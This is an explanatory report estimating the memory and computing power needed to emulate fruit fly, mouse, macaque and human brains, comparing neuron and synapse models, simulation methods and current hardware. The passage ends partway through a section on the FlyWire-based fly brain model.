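# Computing power needed to emulate fly, mouse, macaque and human brains

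## What it means to run a brain on a computer, and why smaller brains come first

Whole brain emulation would mean building a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings cell by cell, closely enough to behave as the brain does. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion, and nobody expects to emulate the human brain first. Researchers already run programs with as many model neurons as a fly brain has, and others with as many as a human brain has. These programs differ so much in what they contain that neuron count alone is a poor guide to what a run has achieved.

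### Neurons, synapses and model cells

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage, and if it rises above a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that change the receiving cell's voltage. One neuron often connects to another at several of these junctions, called synaptic contacts. Modellers usually merge all the contacts from one neuron to another into a single connection and represent its strength with one number, called a weight.

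A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, usually with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from slice to slice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found complete maps only for small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the fruit fly. *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system covers over 166,000 neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A fly model can therefore use measured wiring, while a model of a whole mammalian brain has to use statistical wiring, in which the programmer draws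 connections at random from estimated probabilities.

A wiring map leaves open how each cell responds to what it receives. For that a modeller needs equations, and the cheap choice is a point neuron, a model cell without shape that has only one or a few changing numbers. The usual example is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Incoming current raises the voltage, the voltage drains back towards its resting value, and when it reaches the threshold the program records a spike and resets it. In symbols:

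τ · du/dt = −(u − E) + R · I(t); when u ≥ θ, record a spike and set u = E

Here u is the voltage, E the resting voltage, θ the threshold, I(t) the incoming current and R the membrane's electrical resistance. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage decays. The model represents wiring by adding a connection's weight to I(t) shortly after the upstream neuron spikes. Under a steady current the voltage settles towards E + R·I, so the cell fires only if R·I exceeds θ − E. With a resting voltage of −65 millivolts and a threshold of −50, that difference is 15 millivolts, so a steady input that would raise the voltage by 14 millivolts never produces a spike.

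A computer works through this in small time steps. If the current stays constant over a step of length h, the voltage at the end of the step is exactly

u(t + h) = E + R·I + (u(t) − E − R·I) · e^(−h/τ)

The exponential factor is the same at every step, so the program computes it once and then needs only a few additions and multiplications per neuron at each step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The model is too simple to reproduce bursts of spikes or shifting thresholds. The Izhikevich model, a point neuron with two variables and four adjustable parameters, reproduces many of those firing patterns with a similar number of operations if the time steps are coarse.

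A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's shape by dividing the branching cell into connected pieces. Each piece has its own voltage and ion currents, which are flows of sodium, potassium and other charged atoms through channels in the membrane. The equations for those currents usually follow those that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 from work on the squid's giant axon. For each piece, they involve four or more variables and require from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Further terms describe the current flowing between neighbouring pieces. Unlike a point neuron, a multi-compartment neuron can produce a local spike in one input branch, or respond specially when two inputs arrive on that branch together. Some modellers use thousands of pieces per cell, while others think that two to five are enough for many purposes.

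Either kind of cell can have fixed or changeable connections. Modeling plasticity, the lasting change in the strength of synapses, requires an extra rule for updating those strengths. A model without plasticity cannot form new memories.

### What a run consumes

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed an expert workshop in Oxford, lists three things the computer must supply: storage, processor power, and bandwidth between processors. A widely used test case, the Potjans and Diesmann model, shows how unevenly a simulation uses these resources. It represents the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million connections. Its wiring is generated from statistics on rat and cat brains.

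Working memory has to hold the current state of every neuron and the details of every connection. Each connection needs at least a target, a weight and a delay, and this circuit has nearly 3,900 connections per neuron, so the connections take up most of the memory. The simulation needs relatively little arithmetic. Computer scientists measure processing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. At 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, the 77,000 neurons need about 3 billion operations for each simulated second, and an ordinary graphics card can perform trillions in a second.

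Simulating a network of spiking neurons takes time mostly because the spikes have to be moved. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle of a simulation into four phases. The processors update their neurons and note which have fired, pack those spikes into buffers, exchange the buffers, and deliver each spike by looking up its targets and adding the weights. In the paper's runs of the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, the network fired roughly 250,000 spikes per simulated second, each with about 3,880 targets. That makes close to a billion deliveries per simulated second, many of them to scattered places in memory. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. The whole circuit just fitted into four Graphcore chips, which keep fast memory beside each processing core,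 and ran 22.7 times faster than biology. On eight chips, the best speed fell to 15.6 times faster.

Programmers can cut the traffic in several ways. A clock-driven program updates every element at every time step, while an event-driven one updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. NEST, the simulator in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), uses the first method for neurons, which receive spikes constantly, and the second for synapses, which are mostly idle. Because spikes take time to cross synapses, its processors need to exchange them only at intervals equal to the shortest delay in the network. Neuromorphic chips reduce traffic through their hardware, placing memory beside many small processors that send spikes as short messages. They are not necessarily fast, however. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine, at first ran the same cortical circuit 20 times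 slower than real time, and reached real time only after engineers redistributed the synaptic work for that model.

The gap between processing speed and data transfer has grown. According to figures cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed rose about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth rose 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips rose 1.4-fold. A brain model that was limited by arithmetic speed twenty years ago is now more likely to be limited by memory capacity or data transfer.

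Simulation speed is usually given as a slowdown factor, the number of seconds of computing time needed to simulate one second of brain time. A factor of 1 is real time, and smaller values are faster. The ratio is called the "realtime factor" in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) and many other papers. Schöfmann and colleagues' best run had a factor of 0.044. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 run of 22 million six-compartment neurons on an IBM supercomputer that had a factor of 5,942. At a factor of 65, simulating one day of brain time takes more than two months, which makes learning hard to study and a live connection to a physical robot impossible. The simulation may still be a good model, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow a successful emulation to run at a different speed from the original.

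### Simulation and emulation

They took the word emulation from computer science, where one program can mimic another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation, in their usage, mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description". A footnote makes this precise. Let the brain have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a rule g turn the state into outputs O:

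x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each brain state is paired with one model state. A model that produces the right outputs only through a clever choice of G does not emulate the brain.

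The definition is too strict if taken literally, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then behaves as the original might have.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction but require a match at a "chosen" level of biophysical detail instead of the roadmap's "suitable" level. The change matters because whether a level is suitable depends on how brains work. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a scale below which the details stop mattering to behaviour, much as a programmer can work with bits and ignore the currents in the transistors. If no such scale exists, they wrote, whole brain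 emulation is infeasible. A modeller who is free to choose the level could pick point neurons, reproduce their dynamics, and still end up with something that behaves nothing like the animal.

The 2025 survey avoids this by treating faithfulness, or how closely a model's predictions match biological measurements, as a separate quantity. It also sets a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", and grades models on seven properties: wiring, share of neurons included, cell types, plasticity, detail of the neuron model, time resolution, and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond. It reserves the label "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

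Its example of a simulation that is not an emulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Even specialists still use these terms loosely. Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, but says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

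### Smaller brains as steps

The 2008 roadmap suggests emulating a sequence of animals, each to test something different. The first would be something like *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has the same fixed set of cells in every individual. An insect or snail would come next, to test whether the method produces appropriate behaviour, including learning. If the experimenters trained the animal before scanning its brain, they could check whether the emulation remembers the training. A mouse or rat would test whether the method works on mammalian anatomy. A larger mammal would provide evidence on safety, and on how well individuality, memory and skills survive, before anyone tried a human.

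The differences in size between these brains are roughly known. Schons estimates that a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom give the macaque 14% of the human number of synapses and the mouse 0.1%, so a macaque has about 140 times as many synapses as a mouse, and a human about seven times as many as a macaque. If a type of model runs at one size, we can calculate its memory and processing needs at the next size by multiplication, as long as the level of detail stays the same. Communication needs are harder to predict, as the eight-chip run shows.

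The stronger reason to start with small brains is that researchers can test the models better. They can switch chosen neurons on or off in a living fly and compare the result with the model's prediction. In larval zebrafish, they have recorded activity across about 80% of the brain. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, between 1% and 2% of the total, and recordings in humans cover only tiny regions and are made during medical treatment. Larger brains are therefore harder to test models against, and those models also need more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers should first use small animals to find out which biological details matter, because they can measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual. They can then use what they learn to fill the gaps in mammals.

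It is uncertain how far those lessons will apply to larger brains, since a fly has no cortex. Small animals are also not always easy to study. Researchers have had a connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986, yet the best recordings capture about half its neurons, and less than a third when it moves freely. Schons attributes this to the worm's motion, because it swings its head and twists its body faster than tracking software can follow as it crawls.

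### Running a model and emulating a brain

Hardware sufficiency means that an existing machine can hold and run a model of a given brain at a stated level of detail and speed. A successful run proves this, but only comparison with the living brain can show whether that level of detail makes the model an emulation. People often treat a successful run as proof of emulation, usually because the model has an impressive number of neurons.

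In 2005, Izhikevich ran a model with 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses on a cluster of 27 processors, which took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. The connections would not have fitted in the machine's memory, so the program generated them afresh whenever it needed them. That method works for random wiring, but no formula can regenerate the measured wiring of an actual brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 times slower than real time. Schons calls that effort "basic" because the researchers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team has since shown that a network with as many neurons and connections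 as the human cortex could run on the supercomputer JUPITER, but it also quotes Nowotny, of the University of Sussex, as saying, "We can't actually build brains."

There is little doubt about the hardware for emulating a fly brain, so the debate is about the model. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced an emulation of a complete fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain code built on an academic model from 2024 and that the company had not released the new code linking the brain to the body. In September, after hobbyists had used a fly connectome to play video games, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) objected in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation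 to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had been trained heavily on a single music track and made little use of the fly's supposed visual input.

The two claims are connected in one respect, because the hardware an emulation requires depends on how much detail it turns out to need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model that averages over populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks single molecules.

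## How to estimate the memory and processing each brain needs

A first estimate of the memory a brain model needs is the number of neurons and synapses multiplied by the amount of data the program stores for each. For processing, the same counts are multiplied by how often the program updates them. Two processing estimates for a mammal's brain can differ by a factor of 40 or more, even with identical neuron and synapse counts, because they assume different schedules for updating the synapses.

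### Counting neurons and synapses

Neuron counts are the most certain numbers in the calculation. The fly, mouse and human counts in the table below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the 2025 survey. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007) estimated about 6.4 billion neurons for the rhesus macaque in *Cellular Scaling Rules for Primate Brains*. They dissolved the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it under a microscope.

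Synapse counts are harder to estimate. Maps of the whole fly brain show about 50 million synaptic contacts, or roughly 360 per neuron. Nobody has traced a whole mouse brain, so its total has to be estimated by multiplying synapse density by brain volume. The website gives a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, close to the 523 million that software detected in the mapped piece of mouse visual cortex, and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. That makes 210 to 230 billion synapses, or about 3,100 per neuron. This estimate assumes that synapses are as dense throughout the brain as in visual cortex, even though fibre tracts contain hardly any.

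The website lists the number of synapses in the human brain as "TBD". The essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* uses 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Schons says the 14,000-GPU human-scale run used five to ten times too few synapses per neuron, at 600, which implies a total of 260 to 520 trillion. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives an upper figure of a quadrillion. The highest of these figures is about six times the lowest, so memory estimates based on them vary by the same factor.

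Sandberg and Bostrom's ratio puts the macaque's synapse count at 14% of the human count. Applied to 170 trillion human synapses, it gives the macaque 24 trillion, or about 3,700 per neuron. This is the least certain estimate here because both the human count and the ratio are uncertain.

The number of synapses per neuron rises from fly to mouse and falls from mouse to human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) reports that neurons increase 500-fold and brain volume 10,000-fold from fly to mouse. The synapse counts above increase about 4,400-fold. From mouse to human, neurons increase 1,200-fold but synapses only about 770-fold.

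Electron microscopy supports the idea that primate neurons are more sparsely connected than mouse neurons. Wildenberg and colleagues (2021) compared matching cell types in the upper layers of mouse and macaque visual cortex, and found that the macaque cells received two to five times fewer synapses. Loomba and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence in samples that included human cortex. If the macaque's average number of synapses per neuron across the whole brain were also two to five times lower than the mouse's, its brain would have between 4 and 10 trillion synapses, well under the 24 trillion above. That is a large extrapolation from small pieces of cortex, because most of a mammal's neurons are elsewhere, mainly in the cerebellum. Still, scaling up a mouse model by neuron count alone will probably overestimate the memory and processing a primate brain needs.

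### Memory

The memory formula has two terms:

memory = S · b(synapse) + N · b(neuron)

Here S is the number of synapses, N is the number of neurons, and each b is the number of bytes the program stores per item. Eight bytes are about enough for a synapse of fixed strength, with four for the target neuron and four for the weight and delay together. Four bytes can number about 4.3 billion neurons, which is enough even for a human brain if each processor numbers only the neurons it holds.

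A synapse whose strength varies from moment to moment needs more. Two further four-byte variables bring the total to 16 bytes. The essay on emulation and AI reaches a similar figure by a different route. It allows about 100 bits for each synapse's connectivity, weight, type and position on the receiving cell, which is 12.5 bytes, and so arrives at roughly 2 petabytes for a human brain. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, or a million gigabytes.)

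Synapses take up almost all the memory. A mouse neuron's 3,100 synapses need nearly 50,000 bytes. The cell itself, with five compartments and four variables in each, needs only 80 bytes at four bytes per variable, or about 100 with some bookkeeping. Doubling the detail of the cells therefore hardly changes the total.

Merging contacts into connections shrinks the synapse term, since ten contacts between the same two neurons are stored as one item instead of ten. This loses nothing in a point-neuron model, which doesn't represent where on the neuron each input lands. In a multi-compartment model, contacts that land on different compartments must be stored separately.

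### Operations

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate processing with a method from Skocik and Long (2014). They write out a model's equations, count the arithmetic operations needed to advance them by one time step, and multiply by the number of steps. The step length matters because some models need shorter steps than others to stay accurate. Simulating an Izhikevich neuron takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond if rough answers are acceptable, but hundreds or even thousands if the solution has to be accurate. The calculations below all use a step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second.

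The survey estimates the computing needs of two models. The simplified model combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses that pass a current that rises and fades smoothly after each spike. The moderately complex model gives every neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion currents, and uses the Tsodyks-Markram synapse, which weakens or strengthens over fractions of a second depending on how recently it was active. The underlying data repository from Zanichelli and colleagues lists 3.45 million operations per simulated second for each five-compartment neuron and 80,000 for each Tsodyks-Markram synapse, or 345 and eight operations per time step, respectively.

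Eight operations is very little. The trouble is that a clock-driven program performs them 10,000 times a second for every synapse, and almost all of that work is unnecessary. The Tsodyks-Markram model shows why. It gives each synapse a supply of transmitter, x, which is 1 when full and 0 when empty. A spike uses up a fraction u of whatever is there, and the supply then recovers with a time constant τ:

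between spikes, dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ; at a spike, x drops by u · x

A clock-driven program follows the recovery in small increments. But the recovery has an exact solution over any interval Δ that contains no spike:

x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) · e^(−Δ/τ)

An event-driven program can therefore wait until the next spike arrives to update the synapse, then calculate its recovery in one step. The fraction u and the synaptic current also decay exponentially, so they can be updated the same way. Each update requires three exponentials at 20-odd operations each, plus the effect of the new spike and some bookkeeping, so 100 operations is a reasonable round figure.

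In the Potjans-Diesmann cortical circuit, neurons fire about three times per second on average. Between two spikes, a clock-driven program takes about 3,300 steps at eight operations each, or some 27,000 operations. The event-driven program does the same job with 100, a saving of about 270 to one. In symbols, with h for the step length, r for the firing rate and c for the operations per update, visit or step:

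clock-driven: FLOP/s = (N · c(neuron) + S · c(synapse)) / h

event-driven: FLOP/s = N · c(neuron) / h + S · r · c(visit)

Halving the step length doubles all the processing in the clock-driven formula, but only the neuron processing in the event-driven formula. Event-driven synapse processing depends on how active the brain is. The rate of three spikes per second is an assumption for all four animals, and doubling it would double the event-driven synapse processing.

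Simple neurons with fixed synapses need even less processing. Smooth pulses of the same shape add together, so the program can keep one running total for each neuron instead of one pulse for each synapse. Delivering a spike then takes about two operations, and updating the neuron takes about four per step.

### The four brains worked through

The table applies these figures to all four brains, running in real time. "Detailed" means five-compartment neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses, and "simple" means integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses.

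| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 6.4 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 220 billion | 24 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Memory, simple (8 bytes per synapse) | 0.4 GB | 1.8 TB | 190 TB | 1.4 PB |
| Memory, detailed (16 bytes per synapse) | 0.8 GB | 3.5 TB | 380 TB | 2.7 PB |
| Detailed: neuron updates, FLOP/s | 4.8 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
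| Detailed: synapses, clock-driven, FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Detailed: synapses, event-driven, FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^10 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^15 | 5.1 × 10^16 |
| Detailed: total, clock-driven, FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Detailed: total, event-driven, FLOP/s | 5.0 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| Simple: total, event-driven, FLOP/s | 5.9 × 10^9 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^15 |

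In the clock-driven totals, synapses account for about 90% of the computation in the fly and 98% or more in the mammals. A five-compartment neuron needs as much computation per second as 43 clock-driven synapses, and all four brains have far more than 43 synapses per neuron. Replacing these neurons with simple ones would therefore reduce the total very little.

With event-driven processing, neurons take most of the arithmetic instead of synapses. A detailed neuron needs as much arithmetic as 11,500 synapses, which is more than any of the four brains has per neuron. The complexity of the neurons therefore begins to matter. Replacing the detailed neurons and synapses with simple ones cuts the human total by a factor of nearly 80.

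In the table, event-driven synapses reduce the detailed model's total about 9-fold for the fly and 40- to 70-fold for the mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues say the reduction is several orders of magnitude for every animal, even when Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are still clock-driven. That looks too optimistic for this model. Even if the synapses needed no computation, the human total could not fall below the 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s that the neurons need, which is 1/47 of the total with clock-driven synapses.

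They are more cautious about dense, busy networks, where the overhead of tracking so many events could cancel the savings. If we count only arithmetic and assume 100 operations per visit, neurons would have to fire 800 times a second before the event-driven method needed as much computation as the clock-driven one. Bookkeeping and scattered memory access could lower that threshold considerably, but probably not to a few spikes per second.

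### The 2025 estimates

According to the survey, a single modern graphics card could run a fly brain, a fairly small cluster of cards could run a mouse brain, and a very large cluster could run a human brain. The estimates on its website are 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, and 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain.

The human numbers agree well with the table, but the mouse numbers are about half the table's or less, probably because of a difference in synapse count. At 80,000 operations per synapse per second, 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for 60 to 125 billion synapses, whereas multiplying the website's own figures for density and volume gives about 220 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that reliable whole-brain synapse counts are hard to obtain, and they left the zebrafish larva out of the hardware estimates because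 they lacked a reliable count for it.

Schons gives hardware counts of about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, using the simplest possible neurons. Memory explains these counts better than arithmetic speed does. A single processor can supply the roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s that the simple mouse model in the table needs. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI work, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the mouse model's 1.8 terabytes fill 22 of them and the human model's 1.4 petabytes fill 17,000. By the same measure, the simple macaque model needs about 2,400 chips.

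He also gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron. The detailed human model falls within both ranges if it is event-driven, needing 32 kilobytes and about 4 million operations per second per neuron. If it is clock-driven, it needs about 160 million operations per second per neuron, 40 times as many. When two published estimates differ this much, it makes sense to check which method each one assumed before looking for a disagreement about biology.

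El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough on paper to hold the detailed human model with 170 trillion synapses. If it could work at its full speed, it would run that model about eight times slower than real time with clock-driven synapses. With event-driven synapses, it would need about a fifth of its processing capacity to run the model in real time. But the human synapse count is uncertain, and at 16 bytes per synapse El Capitan's memory would be full at about 340 trillion synapses, near the middle of the range that Schons implies. A quadrillion synapses would need 16 petabytes.

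Memory has grown much more slowly than speed, so older machines had more memory relative to their speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, more than enough to store the detailed mouse model, but at 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s it would have run that model at least seven times slower than real time. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator but has only 540 times as much memory.

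Neuromorphic machines also run short of synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has, but only about 60% of the mouse synapses estimated above. Neuron count alone is therefore not enough to call such a machine mouse-scale, because synapses are the larger requirement. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, has more of both than a fly. It still may not be able to reproduce the fly's particular wiring, since neuromorphic hardware often restricts which neurons can connect.

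### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these figures count the arithmetic in the equations and assume the machine can do it at full speed. The survey bases its comparison on 16-bit arithmetic, for which chipmakers quote their highest numbers. By its figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip. At that rate, 14,000 chips could do the arithmetic for a clock-driven simulation of the human brain.

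The chip reaches this rate only on dense matrix multiplication, which has its own special circuits and is the main operation in training language models. Updating neurons and delivering spikes is not matrix multiplication, so it runs on the H100's ordinary 32-bit circuits. Nvidia rates these at 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and at that speed the same job takes about 200,000 chips.

Low precision can also stop a simulated neuron's voltage from changing when it should. A 16-bit number near −65, a typical resting voltage in millivolts, can change only in steps of about 0.06. If a neuron's time constant is 10 milliseconds, its voltage moves about 1% of the way to its target in each 0.1-millisecond step. Once the voltage is within 3 millivolts of the target, that movement rounds to zero and the voltage stops changing. A programmer can avoid this by measuring voltages from the resting level or by storing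 them in 32 bits. Either fix is easy, but the need for one means that a simulation cannot be assumed to reach the quoted peak.

Moving data is a larger problem than arithmetic, and the FLOP/s count doesn't measure it. If a clock-driven program reads 16 bytes for each synapse at every step, the human model needs about 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so the human model would need about 9 million chips. One H100 can easily do the arithmetic for the fly, but the fly model would need 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it would run almost three times slower than real time. Any sensible program would avoid reading every synapse at every step, so the survey's finding that one card is enough for a fly is still believable.

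Event-driven delivery removes most of the memory traffic. If each neuron fires three times per second and each spike reads or writes 32 bytes at every synapse it reaches, the human model moves about 1.6 × 10^16 bytes per second, which 5,400 H100s could handle at their rated bandwidth. Storing the model already takes 34,000 H100s, so each would need only about a sixth of its rated bandwidth, though scattered memory access might not reach even that.

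For the survey's memory estimates, Zanichelli and colleagues assume that the network between chips will not be the bottleneck, but they doubt this assumption. They cite Kunkel and colleagues (2014), who identified the bandwidth between processors as a main obstacle for spiking networks. They also cite Cremonesi and colleagues (2020), who found that memory bandwidth and communication delays limited every kind of neuron simulation they studied, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones.

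None of this changes whether a machine can emulate a fly brain, because the margin is so wide. For a mouse brain, it affects how large a cluster the emulation needs and how much slower than real time it runs. For a human brain, it could determine whether a machine that looks sufficient on paper can run the emulation.

### The 2008 range and a different question

Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain, with storage from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The range leaves out the roadmap's most extreme case, 10^43 FLOP/s. The human entries in the table run from 4.5 × 10^15 to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, all in the bottom third of the quoted range on a logarithmic scale. Different assumptions about bytes per synapse or event-driven code change an estimate within that third. An estimate goes much higher only if it assumes that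 an emulation must represent chemistry inside the cell.

Existing molecular simulations show how computationally demanding emulation would be if that belief were correct. Programs that track individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. The survey calls it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time, and predicts that such work will contribute indirectly, by supplying better numbers for simpler models. That seems right as a prediction of what researchers will do, but it doesn't show that the simpler models will be good enough.

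People sometimes compare these numbers with a much lower and more famous one. Coefficient Giving's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. That estimate is for matching the brain's abilities with whatever software does so best. A program could do this without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron, so the estimate can't be used to work out how much computing power an emulation needs.

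### What the estimates leave out

Both of the survey's models omit long-term plasticity. Adding it would increase the demand on memory more than the amount of arithmetic. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires up to some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If this rule needs two more four-byte variables per synapse, the detailed human model grows from 2.7 to 4.1 petabytes. The program also has to access a synapse when either neuron fires, instead of only when the sending one does, which roughly doubles the number of accesses. These increases are tolerable, but rules that track calcium or protein levels inside each synapse could need many more variables, and nobody knows how many are necessary.

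Five compartments per neuron may also be too few. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that highly detailed models could need hundreds. With 300, the neuron updates for a human brain rise 60-fold to 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than the clock-driven synapses need. Event-driven programming helps little here, because Hodgkin-Huxley currents change continuously and must be computed even between spikes. Of the omissions whose effect can be estimated, this one adds the most to the processing speed needed. If detailed cell shapes turn out to be essential, the event-driven totals in the table are too low.

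Neither model includes neuromodulators or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Neuromodulators might need little memory and processing if one slowly changing concentration per brain region is enough, since that adds only a handful of variables. If every synapse responds according to its own mix of receptors, the extra memory and processing per synapse must again be multiplied by 170 trillion. There is no agreed set of equations for glia from which to estimate their requirements.

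The survey also estimates only the computing needed to run a finished model. Researchers must first fit the model by running it many times and adjusting its parameters until its activity matches recordings from living animals. A thousand passes over an hour of recordings would take six weeks on a machine that simulates the brain in real time, and more than 13 years at 1/120th of real time, the speed Schons gives for the 14,000-GPU human-scale run. The survey gives no general figure for fitting because the computing required varies so much with the model, the data and the fitting method. It describes the shortage of experimental data as a bigger barrier than hardware. That is probably true at present, since even a laboratory with a machine powerful enough to fit a model of a whole mouse brain would have recordings from fewer than 2% of the brain's neurons.

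## Running the fruit fly brain on ordinary computers

By the estimates above, a simple model of the fly brain needs less than half a gigabyte of memory and about 6 billion operations per simulated second, which a laptop can manage. Several groups have run such a model and published how fast it ran, so we can check these estimates. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the model from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult fly's brain, and described it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

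Earlier modellers had to guess most of the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two attempts, from 2019 and 2022, that covered about 14 to 15% of the fly's neurons and inferred connections from evidence such as the distance between cells. The 2022 model used detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, but without a complete connectome neither model could predict much about particular neurons. Shiu and colleagues instead combined measured wiring with one of the simplest neuron models available.

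### The model as a computing job

The original model uses the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell for all 127,400 neurons, which differ only in their connections. Later runs use a fuller release of the map, with about 140,000 neurons. Each cell has two variables, both in millivolts: v is its voltage above rest, and g is the input it is currently receiving.

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms, dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

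when a spike arrives over a connection of weight w, g rises by w

when v exceeds 7 mV, record a spike, set v and g to 0, and hold v there for 2.2 ms

The 7 millivolts are the difference between the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and the threshold of −45 millivolts. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to travel between any two connected neurons.

The program calculates the weight of each connection by multiplying the number of synaptic contacts between the two neurons, taken from the connectome, by 0.275 millivolts. The weight is negative (inhibitory) if the sending neuron releases GABA or glutamate, and positive (excitatory) otherwise. Other researchers' software had predicted which transmitter each neuron releases from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 millivolt constant themselves. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second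 made a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants came from earlier work on flies.

These equations can be solved by hand for a single incoming spike. If the cell starts at rest, its voltage t milliseconds after the spike arrives is

v(t) = (w/3) · (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

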